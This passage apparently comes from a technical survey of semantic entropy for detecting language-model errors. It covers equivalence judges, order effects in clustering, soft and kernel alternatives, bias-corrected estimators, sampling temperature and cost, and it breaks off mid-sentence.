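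Tang and colleagues' instructions for database queries handle extra detail more carefully. Suppose someone asks for each hotel's rating, and the database holds both a star rating and a guest score. The prompt treats queries that return the star rating, the guest score, or both as three different readings of the request. A query that returns the star rating and the hotel's city only adds context, so it counts as the same as one that returns the star rating alone. The test is whether the added detail answers the question in another way, and it would work for ordinary text too.

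### How well the judges do

Kuhn and colleagues did the classic check of DeBERTa in 2023. They hand-labelled 300 answers from OPT, a 2022 model, for each of two question sets. DeBERTa's labels matched theirs 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages (the paper's appendix has 95.3%). When they raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy on 100 hand-labelled cases fell to 61%.

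An accuracy of 93% per comparison doesn't measure how accurately the judge groups the answers, because one wrong comparison can change the groups. Suppose ten answers all mean the same, and the judge compares the first with each of the other nine. If it were wrong 7.3% of the time, independently for each pair, it would get all nine right only about half the time. Otherwise, at least one answer would end up in a separate group, and a single misplaced answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. Real errors are not independent, and identical answers are easy to match, so the true rate of grouping errors may be quite different.

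*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked whole groups of answers. A larger DeBERTa model grouped short answers to factual questions. Claude 4.5 then judged whether each group held only one meaning and whether different groups held different ones, and people reviewed its verdicts. The audit found 94% accuracy. Most errors came from DeBERTa putting differently worded refusals, such as answers beginning "I am not sure, but...", into separate groups. The reviewers saw Claude's verdicts before forming their own, so they may have caught fewer of its mistakes than independent labellers would.

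*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of about 94% from Lamb and colleagues to support using a language model to group answers. The figure seems to come from the same audit, since the typical error is also the same. If so, it doesn't support that use, because in that audit DeBERTa grouped the answers and the language model checked the groups.

Judges show larger weaknesses on harder pairs. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested several kinds of judge on sets of 1,000 pairs, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning the same.

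| Judge | Pairs | Average score | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Two correct answers of very different length | 0.29 | High |
| Entailment model | A bare answer and a full sentence, both correct | 0.27 | High |
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | 0.91 | Low |

The sentence encoder compares embeddings, so it overlooks a changed fact when the rest of the sentence stays the same. The entailment model makes the opposite error and treats equivalent answers as different. Its low scores are compatible with the earlier 93%, because Kuhn and colleagues labelled ordinary samples while Hoche and colleagues picked pairs likely to cause trouble. Still, the low scores suggest that a language model will look more uncertain than it is if it sometimes replies in one word and sometimes in a paragraph.

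Hoche and colleagues then trained their own judge on sampled answers, teaching it to rate two correct answers to a question as similar and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Replacing the usual judges with this one improved error detection in 120 of 126 tests. The best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

This is good evidence that the comparison step matters, but the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same. That works for "1998" and "1 October 1998", which a grader would normally both accept, but not for "Name one Spanish-speaking country", where "Peru" and "Chile" are both correct but differ in meaning. Part of the improvement may also come from matching the judge's criterion for sameness to the grader's criterion for correctness, since AUROC measures how well a score predicts the grader's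 verdict. The BSkyB flag was a mismatch between these two criteria, because the grouping was stricter than any sensible grader would be.

For very short answers, exact matching may be enough. *Anchor and Check* (2026) uses it after normalizing the answers. Replacing exact matching with a small entailment model on two trivia datasets lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every agreement-based method, but the differences between methods over the full set of tests changed by at most 0.4 points. The paper limits this conclusion to the one entailment model it tried. Still, the result is a reason to test a more sophisticated judge against plain string matching before adopting it.

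### Choosing and testing a standard

Two answers should count as the same if the person asking would do the same thing after reading either one. If a quiz player would write down the same thing after reading "1998" or "1 October 1998", the answers are the same. If a lawyer would have to look up the date after reading the first but not the second, they are different, though it would be more helpful to mark "1998" as incomplete than as a conflicting date. When nobody knows who is asking, the tester can report entropy with answers grouped by exact claim and again with them grouped by year. High entropy only by exact claim means that detail is missing, while high entropy by both means that the years conflict.

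The next step is to write this standard into the judge's prompt. For the quiz player, it might read: "Two answers are the same if they name the same year. Ignore the day and the month. If an answer names no year, or more than one, reply 'unclear'." A few worked examples help, especially of pairs near the boundary. Relying on a general word like "specificity" is risky, because models don't always recognise how specific a term is. When Ellinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, rate how coarse different terms were, it put 82% of pairs from the same hierarchy in the right order and often gave several levels the same rating.

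Refusals need their own rule. If the judge treats ten differently worded refusals as different answers, the model looks uncertain, but if it merges them, the entropy is 0 and the model looks certain, although it hasn't answered. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided". Counting refusals separately would be more informative, because it would distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that gives ten different answers.

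Researchers need to test the judge on pairs of answers that people have labelled with the asker's purpose in mind and without seeing the judge's verdicts. The pairs should come from the model under study and include difficult cases: short and long versions of one answer, near-identical sentences with one changed fact, different names for the same person, and refusals. Researchers should also give the judge each pair in both orders, since order should not affect the verdict.

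A single accuracy figure for grouping answers is not enough, because the two kinds of error have opposite effects. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* points out, splitting equivalent answers makes a model's outputs look more inconsistent than they are, while merging different answers hides real inconsistency. Common checks detect only wrong merges. Testoni and Calixto inspected 50 groups to see whether the answers inside each one were similar, which can't reveal two groups that should have been one. The credal paper counts prompts where a single group contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't, which also misses wrong splits. Testoni and Calixto report that a clinician agreed with their automatic judge 89% of the time, but that judge assessed whether answers were correct, not whether two answers were the same. They also had it grade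 one random answer from each group and applied the result to the whole group, so a wrong merge could cause a wrong answer to be counted as correct.

The tester should report the judge's error rate separately for pairs that people labelled "same" and pairs they labelled "different". The test need not include a huge number of pairs, but a small number leaves the error rate very uncertain. A judge that makes no wrong merges in 100 "different" pairs could still have a true error rate of about 3%, and one that makes none in 20 could have a rate of about 14%.

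## Grouping answers when sameness is not transitive

Semantic entropy requires each answer to be in exactly one cluster, so that the clusters' shares add up to 1. When a judge compares answers two at a time, its verdicts are easy to turn into clusters if they are consistent with each other, but often they aren't.

### What clusters presuppose

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, states the condition. "Means the same as" divides a set of texts into separate clusters only if it is an *equivalence relation*, which requires three properties:

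- Reflexivity: every text means the same as itself.
- Symmetry: if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- Transitivity: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

Testing both directions of a pair ensures symmetry. Transitivity is harder to ensure because it involves three texts, and the judge compares only two at a time.

Exact logical equivalence is transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Judged sameness can fail to be transitive for several reasons. One is vagueness. A judge that accepts population figures within 0.1 million of each other will match 2.0 million with 2.1 million and 2.1 million with 2.2 million, but not 2.0 million with 2.2 million. Differing specificity has the same effect under any rule that merges compatible answers. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "March 1998" and "June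 1998", which are incompatible with each other. The judge can also be wrong about one of the three pairs. A better judge would make fewer such mistakes, but it still couldn't determine which of the two dates "1998" belongs with.

Kuhn and colleagues rely on transitivity in their main text to save comparisons, but qualify it in an appendix. They describe their entailment test there as slightly "soft", because it sometimes matches answers that aren't quite equivalent, and acknowledge that the clusters might depend on the order of the comparisons. They found no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs, but they did not measure how often the order changed a result. *Propaganda AI* (2025), which groups answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, assumes transitivity and concludes that processing the answers in sequence is safe. That conclusion requires the judge's verdicts to be transitive,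 but the paper's argument shows only that sameness of meaning is.

### The greedy algorithm

The usual procedure is greedy, which means that it places each answer once and never moves it again:

1. The first answer starts a cluster.
2. The algorithm compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, oldest cluster first.
3. If the judge finds a match, the answer joins that cluster.
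4. If no cluster matches, the answer starts a new one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no answers remain.

(The pseudocode that Kuhn and colleagues print has no instruction to stop at the first match. Without one, an answer could end up in two clusters.)

The procedure saves comparisons by checking each new answer against only the first member of each existing cluster. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all match, and 45, which is every possible pair, if they all differ. This shortcut is harmless when sameness is an equivalence relation, because an answer that matches one member of a cluster matches them all. Without transitivity, the result can depend on which member came first.

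Take three answers to the question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service: A is "1 October 1998", B is "1998" and C is "5 May 1998". The rule merges compatible answers, so B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other.

| Order | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B; C | 0.64 |
| A, C, B | A and B; C | 0.64 |
| B, A, C | A, B and C | 0 |
| B, C, A | A, B and C | 0 |
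| C, A, B | C and B; A | 0.64 |
| C, B, A | C and B; A | 0.64 |

In the order A, B, C, the algorithm groups B with A and then compares C only with A, so C gets its own cluster. The cluster shares are two thirds and one third, and the entropy is 0.64. In the order B, A, C, the algorithm compares both dates with B, "1998", and groups both with it, so there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. In the order C, A, B, B joins C because C's cluster is older.

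The entropy of 0 is the dangerous result because it indicates perfect agreement even though two of the three answers contradict each other. Requiring entailment in both directions would avoid this here. "1998" does not entail either date, so the answers form three clusters in any order, with an entropy of 1.10. But this rule also separates answers that differ only in detail.

### Remedies that keep the clusters

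There are several ways to make the result less arbitrary. They treat the same three dates quite differently.

| Remedy | Entropy for the three dates | Does order matter? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require all pairs in a cluster to match | 0.64 | Only for where B goes | One wrong "different" can split a cluster |
| Link chains of matches | 0 | No | One wrong "same" can merge two clusters |
| Average over all orders | 0.42 | No | No single grouping to inspect |
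| Assign by average match | 0 or 0.64 | Yes | A further setting to choose |
| Report a fine and a coarse grouping | 0.64 and 0 | Only for where B goes | Two numbers instead of one |

Under the all-pairs rule, an answer joins a cluster only if it matches every member. A and C can never share a cluster, which removes the false agreement. B still joins whichever date comes first. The order does not change the entropy of three answers, but it would if the two dates were unequally common. The rule also becomes stricter as a cluster grows, because each new member gives the judge another chance to reject a good match.

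Linking chains goes to the opposite extreme. If A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped together, even if A and C don't match. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinated answers to questions about images, groups answers this way after testing for mutual entailment. The order of the answers no longer matters, but one wrong match can merge two clusters. Suppose ten answers form two clusters of five, which gives 25 pairs with one answer from each cluster. If the judge wrongly matches such a pair 2% of the time, independently for each pair, there is a 40% chance of at least one error, which would merge the clusters and reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0. *HEDGE* also filters out contradictions, which should prevent some of these merges. But even if the filter keeps A and C apart, B matches both and still has to be assigned to a cluster.

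Averaging means running the greedy algorithm on the answers in many orders and taking the mean entropy. Four of the six orders above give 0.64 and two give 0, so the mean is 0.42. This requires no further verdicts if the tester has stored one for every pair. However, no grouping of the three dates has an entropy of 0.42, so the mean does not show which answers the tester counted as the same.

Kaur and colleagues assign answers to clusters differently, borrowing from the Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. An answer's score for an existing cluster is its average match with all the members, not just the first. Its score for a new cluster is α / (α + k), where k is the current number of clusters and α is a parameter they set to 0.5. They convert the scores to probabilities and choose the most probable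 option, so each answer still belongs to exactly one cluster.

Averaging protects against a single misleading comparison but doesn't remove the order effect. Suppose compatible dates score 1 and incompatible ones 0. If the order is A, B, C, then B joins A. C scores the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5, against 0.33 for a new cluster, so it joins too and the entropy is 0. If the order is A, C, B, then C scores 0 against A and starts its own cluster, and the entropy is 0.64. By this calculation, the method separates the conflicting dates in only two of the six orders, while the greedy algorithm separated them in four. Real scores are less clear-cut, and Kaur and colleagues report that varying α from 0.2 to 0.7 made very little difference to performance.

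*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* reports the uncertainty about whether two answers are the same. Its judge is a set of five fine-tuned versions of one model. Two answers are "surely" the same if all five versions classify them as the same, and "possibly" the same if at least one does. The fine grouping uses the sure matches. It takes the answers in order of probability and compares each with the most probable member of every cluster. This procedure makes the result reproducible, but with a looser matching rule it would still merge everything whenever "1998" was the most probable answer. The coarse grouping puts answers together if a chain of possible matches connects them.

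The two groupings can give very different counts of meanings. On CoQA, where the questions are about given passages, answers from Llama-3.1-8B formed 2.98 meanings per prompt under the fine grouping and 1.41 under the coarse one. On TriviaQA the figures were 3.80 and 1.01, so the coarse grouping put nearly everything into one cluster and left almost no variation to measure. The share of CoQA prompts where one cluster held both an answer that matched the reference and one that didn't also rose, from 30% under the fine grouping to 62% under the coarse one. These percentages overstate how often right and wrong answers were mixed. When the researchers checked 40 flagged prompts from a separate development set under the fine grouping, 31 involved correct answers that the reference string failed to match, such as "Five" for "5", and only 7 were real merges of answers at different levels of detail.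 The coarse grouping is mainly useful as a diagnostic, since doubt about which answers are the same doesn't matter for a prompt if both groupings give a similar entropy.

Liu proposes a statistical remedy, which assumes that true clusters exist and that the judge's verdicts are noisy evidence of them. The judge compares every pair of texts, and each "same" verdict links two texts in a graph. Liu assumes that these verdicts appear at one rate within clusters and at another between them. Spectral clustering, a standard way of finding densely connected groups, then recovers the clusters from the overall pattern of links, so a few wrong verdicts need not change the result. Liu proves that if the clusters are of similar size, the error in the entropy from misgrouping shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of texts.

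This method handles judge error well, but it needs the number of clusters in advance. Liu suggests estimating that number by cross-validation, which is hard with only ten answers. The method also assumes that true clusters exist, and this assumption fails for the three dates. The judge is right that "1998" is compatible with both of the others, so there is no judge error to remove.

### Doing without clusters

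The alternative is to keep the similarities between answers without sorting the answers into groups. Methods that do this use graded scores. In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues note that a judge can return such a score as well as a label.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed a soft version of counting clusters in 2024. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give the formula. Every answer is a point in a graph, and the weight between two answers is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. From the weights one computes a matrix called the normalised Laplacian and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are numbers that describe how well connected the graph is. The count is

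U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

A group with no links to the rest contributes an eigenvalue of 0 and so adds 1 to the count. Weaker divisions add a fraction. For the three dates, A entails B but B doesn't entail A, so the weight between them is 0.5. The weight between B and C is also 0.5, and the weight between A and C is 0. If each answer has a weight of 1 with itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 1/3 and 5/6, and the count is 1 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 1.83. Three identical answers would give a count of 1, and three unrelated answers would give 3. The count doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

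The count doesn't depend on how evenly the answers divide. If the groups are completely separate, ten answers split nine to one and ten split five to five both give a count of 2, but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69.

Kernel Language Entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps that information. As Hoche and colleagues describe it, the method builds a graph from the similarities, computes the Laplacian, turns it into a kernel and takes the von Neumann entropy. The von Neumann entropy applies Shannon's formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix, scaled to add up to 1. A related method that is easier to follow skips the kernel and uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix directly. If the answers fall into perfect clusters, the scaled eigenvalues equal the clusters' shares, and the result is the ordinary entropy of those shares. For the three dates with the weights above,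 the scaled eigenvalues are 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.91, which lies between the 0.64 for two clusters and the 1.10 for three. The kernel in the full method spreads similarity along the graph's links, so A and C become somewhat alike through B. Another setting controls how far the similarity spreads.

Do these methods detect errors better? Hoche and colleagues compared them on 18 combinations of model and question set, with 20 answers per question.

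| Method | Average AUROC, entailment judge | Average AUROC, trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, best version | 0.682 | 0.756 |

Dropping the hard clusters but keeping the same entailment model as judge raised AUROC by 0.07. Keeping the clusters and replacing the judge raised it by 0.12. With the better judge, the soft method's advantage shrank to 0.03. Soft methods seem to help partly by reducing the effect of the judge's errors, so they help less when the judge is more accurate.

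McCabe and colleagues ranked the methods by how often each beat the others at detecting wrong answers, across five open models and four question sets with ten samples per question. Kernel Language Entropy and the count by Lin and colleagues shared the top range, first to third, and both ranked above semantic entropy. These rankings don't show how large the differences are. In tests by Kaur and colleagues with GPT-4 as the grader, the soft count came within about 0.2 points of their own method on both question sets.

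An earlier result suggests that the count works because it is soft. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found that a plain count of hard clusters did worse than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.77 on CoQA and 0.79 against 0.83 on TriviaQA. The comparison is rough because the later tests used different models and questions. Still, a single misplaced answer changes a hard count by a whole unit, but changes a soft count by only a fraction if the judge's score was close to the cutoff.

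### Embeddings and their threshold

All these graph methods need a judgment or score for every pair of answers, which means 190 comparisons for 20 answers. Hoche and colleagues measured about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question for these comparisons with an entailment model, and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with their trained encoder. Embeddings are much faster because the model processes each answer only once, and comparing two embeddings takes almost no time.

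The usual similarity between embeddings is the cosine, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Clustering answers this way requires a threshold above which two answers count as the same, and the result depends heavily on it. The credal paper tried two thresholds on the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B and found 1.46 meanings per prompt at 0.5 and 3.22 at 0.8. The threshold therefore sets how finely answers are grouped, but nobody can translate a cosine value into a criterion such as "same year" or "same day".

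There may also be no threshold that works. General-purpose encoders tend to be insensitive to a changed fact, so a contradictory pair can pass even the stricter threshold of 0.8. Using the language model's own internal representations doesn't solve this. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87 for contradictory pairs with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital".

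*HEDGE* chooses the threshold that gives the highest AUROC. This method needs questions with known answers, and it makes "same meaning" depend on what best predicts errors on those questions. A threshold tuned on trivia may therefore be wrong for medical questions, and an AUROC reported on the tuning questions is too high.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, try to choose the number of clusters from the data. They embed each answer together with its question and use k-medoids, an algorithm that picks a given number of actual answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. They run it for two clusters, three clusters and so on, reject any grouping with a loose cluster, and prefer groupings whose clusters are tight and far apart. Because the centres are actual answers, a person can read them to see what each cluster is about.

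The threshold problem returns in another form, because someone has to decide how loose a cluster can be and when adding another stops being worthwhile. Raveendran and colleagues tune both limits separately for each model and question set, again by AUROC. As they describe it, the procedure starts at two clusters and puts everything in one only if the embeddings are practically identical. Ten different wordings of one answer would then always form at least two clusters, and the model would look uncertain when it wasn't.

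### When order matters, and how to check

For many factual questions, order effects are negligible. Exact matching on normalised text is always transitive, so it has no order effects. Strict entailment on short, well-formed answers should have few, which fits what Kuhn and colleagues saw when they inspected their clusters. Order effects are more likely when the rule merges compatible answers, when samples mix vague and precise answers or short and long ones, and when the temperature is high, because the entailment model is then much less reliable.

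A tester can check directly whether the order of the answers affects the clusters. The tester first has the judge compare every pair once and stores the verdicts, because a judge that is itself random could give different verdicts on each run. The tester then looks for triples in which A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C. Ten answers contain 120 triples, and checking them takes no further calls to the judge. If there are no such triples, every order gives the same clusters.

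If the stored verdicts are not transitive, the tester shuffles the answers, say 100 times, regroups them from those verdicts after each shuffle and records the entropy. Suppose the ten samples are four of "1 October 1998", four of "1998" and two of "5 May 1998". The greedy grouping then depends only on which answer comes first.

| First answer | Share of orders | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" | 40% | 0.50 |
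| "1998" | 40% | 0 |
| "5 May 1998" | 20% | 0.67 |

With the same judge, a system that declined to answer above an entropy of 0.4 would answer for 40% of the orderings of the same ten samples and decline for the rest. This effect is large enough to need fixing. If shuffling the samples changes the entropy by only a few hundredths, or never moves it across the cutoff, the greedy algorithm is good enough.

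The inconsistent triples also show which answer causes the inconsistency, and here it is always "1998". Setting the four vague answers aside as incomplete leaves four samples for October and two for May, and the entropy is then 0.64 whatever order the answers are grouped in. The tester should report how many answers were set aside.

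## Drawing samples and computing semantic entropy

Once the answers are in clusters, a tester can compute how widely they spread. For a prompt x, semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

The sum runs over every meaning c that the model could express, and P(c | x) is the total probability of all the texts with that meaning. Nobody can list those texts, so the tester has to estimate the probabilities from a sample.

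### Counting answers or weighting them

*Discrete semantic entropy* uses only counts. If six of ten answers fall into one cluster, that cluster gets a probability of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues proposed this version for models such as GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. As the number of samples grows, each cluster's share of the answers converges to its true probability under the model.

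Farquhar and colleagues' main estimator weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it. It adds up the weights in each cluster and divides by the total weight of all the answers, so that the clusters' shares sum to 1. Each additional token lowers an answer's probability, so long answers would get tiny weights. To reduce this effect, the estimator uses length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them.

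Length normalisation can change which of two answers gets more weight. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. Their raw probabilities are 0.25 and 0.107, so the short answer gets 70% of the weight. After normalisation the weights are 0.5 and 0.8, and the short answer gets 38%.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalisation has some empirical success but "little theoretical justification". It amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer. A normalised weight is also not the probability of any text, so drawing more answers does not make the weighted shares converge to the true ones. Among later papers, *CoE* (2026) defines semantic entropy with length-normalised probabilities, while *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses raw ones. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification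 of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also objects that sequence probabilities can be highly sensitive to small changes in the model.

The choice between counting and weighting usually makes little difference. McCabe and colleagues compared the two sets of cluster shares for five open models on four question sets. On average, the two methods put between 0.1% and 5.3% of the probability in different clusters. Weighting helped mainly when a very rare meaning appeared in a small sample, because its low probability reduced its weight. Counting is simpler, and it is the only option when a service hides token probabilities.

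### A worked example

Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, with top-p set to 0.9 and top-k to 50, and computed semantic entropy from these answers. They drew one more answer at a temperature of 0.1 and graded that one as right or wrong.

Suppose a model is asked for the year of a treaty ten times and answers 1887 six times, 1889 twice, and 1878 and 1891 once each. The discrete entropy is 1.09. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when all ten differ.

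Two of the four years appeared only once. If a sample contains many such singletons, the next answer may well be something new. The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. The *coverage*, meaning the share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is roughly

C = 1 − f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of answers. In the example C is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, so about a fifth of the probability lies with years that have not appeared. Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.8 suggests that there are five in all. That figure is probably low, because the missing fifth could be spread over many rare years. Dividing by the coverage is exact only if all meanings are equally common.

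The Chao-Shen correction, which comes from ecologists' work on counting species, multiplies each meaning's share by the coverage, C, to leave room for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that adjusted share would appear at least once in n answers. This gives more weight to rare meanings that did appear, to account for equally rare ones that did not.

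| Answers in cluster | Share | Entropy term | Share × 0.8 | Chance of appearing in ten answers | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 | 0.48 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.16 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.08 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.08 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Total | 1 | 1.09 | 0.8 | | 1.42 |

The correction raises the entropy by nearly a third, and about three quarters of the increase comes from the two singletons. Because singletons add so much, the corrected entropy is sensitive to clustering errors. If ten answers all mean the same but the judge wrongly splits one off, the discrete entropy is 0.33 instead of 0, and the corrected entropy is 0.53.

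The correction also does nothing when all the answers fall into one cluster. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time. The estimated coverage is then 1, and both versions of the entropy are 0.

### Why ten answers give too low a value

Small samples underestimate entropy partly because they miss some meanings. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common meaning is half as probable as the first, the third a third as probable as the first, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest would appear an average of 0.88 times in ten answers, and about 40% of ten-answer samples would miss it.

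The estimate of semantic entropy is too low on average, even if the tester knows every meaning. Suppose a model gives two answers with different meanings equally often, so the true entropy is 0.69. Two samples agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is therefore 0.35, because no sample of two can give an estimate above 0.69 to offset the zeros.

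To measure the size of the problem, McCabe and colleagues drew 100 answers per question, computed the weighted semantic entropy and treated it as the true value. They then estimated this value from ten answers using the discrete entropy, the Chao-Shen correction and their own hybrid. The hybrid takes the larger of two estimates of the number of meanings, one from Good-Turing and one from the soft count by Lin and colleagues described in the previous section. If all the answers differ, Good-Turing is undefined and the hybrid uses the soft count alone. It then divides the number of observed meanings by the estimated number to get the coverage.

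The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the five models.

| Question set | Discrete entropy | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the smallest error for every model on every question set, but it is still far from exact. On BioASQ its typical error is 0.88 (the square root of 0.77), compared with 1.34 for the discrete entropy. Both are large relative to the 1.09 in the treaty example. The reference value is probably somewhat low too, since it comes from a finite sample and the same uncorrected formula. In a few cases the hybrid greatly overestimated the entropy because a model nearly always gave one answer but a very rare second answer appeared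 among the first ten.

A more accurate estimate of entropy does not necessarily detect errors better. McCabe and colleagues' ranking of error detectors, mentioned in the previous section, also includes the corrected estimates.

| Score | Plausible rank |
|---|---|
| Soft count of meanings | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1 to 3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings | 1 to 4 |
| Entropy over strings | 3 to 4 |
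| Hybrid entropy | 4 to 5 |
| Discrete, weighted or Chao-Shen semantic entropy | 7 to 11 |
| Plain count of observed clusters | 7 to 11 |

An estimated number of meanings thus does about as well as Kernel Language Entropy and is much easier to explain to a user. The plain count of clusters does worse, so the estimate of missing meanings, or the soft similarities behind it, must explain part of the difference. The Chao-Shen correction made the entropy more accurate without clearly improving detection. Entropy over strings ranked surprisingly well, since Farquhar and colleagues found that grouping by meaning clearly helped. The five models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the ranking may be different for larger ones.

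### How many samples to draw

The bias matters less when a tester only wants to rank prompts, because the AUROC does not change if every entropy is too low by a similar amount. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* tests Llama-3.1-8B with 5 to 25 answers per question. The AUROC stayed much the same. Calibration, meaning how well a cluster's share matches its chance of being correct, improved with more answers, and most of that gain came by about ten. Ten is therefore a reasonable default for ranking, but a system that declines to answer above a fixed entropy needs a cutoff chosen for its own sample size.

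Dividing semantic entropy by the logarithm of the sample size does not remove its dependence on sample size. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does this to make scores from different sample sizes comparable. But if a model gives two answers equally often, an evenly split sample from that same model scores 0.69 / ln 10 = 0.30 with ten responses and 0.69 / ln 100 = 0.15 with a hundred.

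Some prompts need more samples than others. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimator, which gives a range of plausible entropies as well as a single value. It draws more answers when that range is still wide, so harder prompts get more samples. With the same average number of samples, this adaptive sampling gave a better AUROC than other estimators of semantic entropy. Even with a fixed number of samples, the Bayesian estimator mostly matched or beat the others, and its advantage was larger with two samples than with five.

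### Choosing a temperature

A low temperature can hide uncertainty. Suppose the first token of an answer decides between two meanings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, which gives an entropy of 0.61. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16 and the entropy is 0.43. At 0.1, the second meaning comes up about once in 4,800 answers, so ten samples will almost certainly agree despite the 0.7 to 0.3 split at a temperature of 1.

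A high temperature makes improbable tokens more likely at every step, so the answers may differ because of stray words rather than the model's uncertainty about the fact. The judge also becomes less reliable, as Kuhn and colleagues found with the garbled answers they sampled at a temperature of 1.5.

Kuhn and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues used 1. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* tests whether a tuned value works better. The researchers took questions with known answers and adjusted a single temperature to improve the model's token probabilities on those answers. They used a second set of questions to choose among the resulting settings and a third for testing. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and use counting to estimate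 each cluster's probability.

| Question set | Tuned temperature | AUROC at 1 / 0.5 / tuned | Calibration error at 1 / 0.5 / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.31 / 0.17 / 0.08 |
| Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.32 / 0.16 |
| SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.57 / 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.06 |

A calibration error of 0.49 means that the largest cluster's share differed from its actual chance of being correct by about 49 percentage points on average. Tuning cut this to 16 points. On SQuAD, where the model answers from a given passage, calibration was already good and tuning did not improve it, though the AUROC still rose. Tuning a single number also worked better overall than two more complicated methods that adjust individual tokens or positions. The researchers think those methods overfit to common words that carry no meaning.

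A temperature of 0.5 beat 1 on nearly every figure in the table. The paper does not explain why, though the models were overconfident and the tuned temperatures are all above 1, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 should have made the results worse. The paper's evidence supports tuning the temperature on one's own model and questions, but it is a poor basis for copying a particular value.

Part of the improvement also depends on which answer gets graded. For the table, the researchers took up to four answers from the largest cluster and counted the model as correct if any of them matched the reference. When they graded a separate greedy answer instead, the AUROC on SQuAD with the tuned temperature fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Grading answers from the distribution whose entropy was measured is sensible, but allowing up to four attempts at a match is also more lenient.

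Some services fix the temperature, so testers can't tune it. They can still adjust the entropy cutoff using questions with known answers.

### What it costs, and cheaper substitutes

Sampling ten extra answers to a question takes several times as much computation as answering it once. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the increase at five to ten times. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, because a model has to produce each one token by token. Comparing them takes much less, because a small entailment model can check many pairs at once.

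Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the extra answers altogether. While a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, from which it derives the scores for the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from this list. To train one, they:

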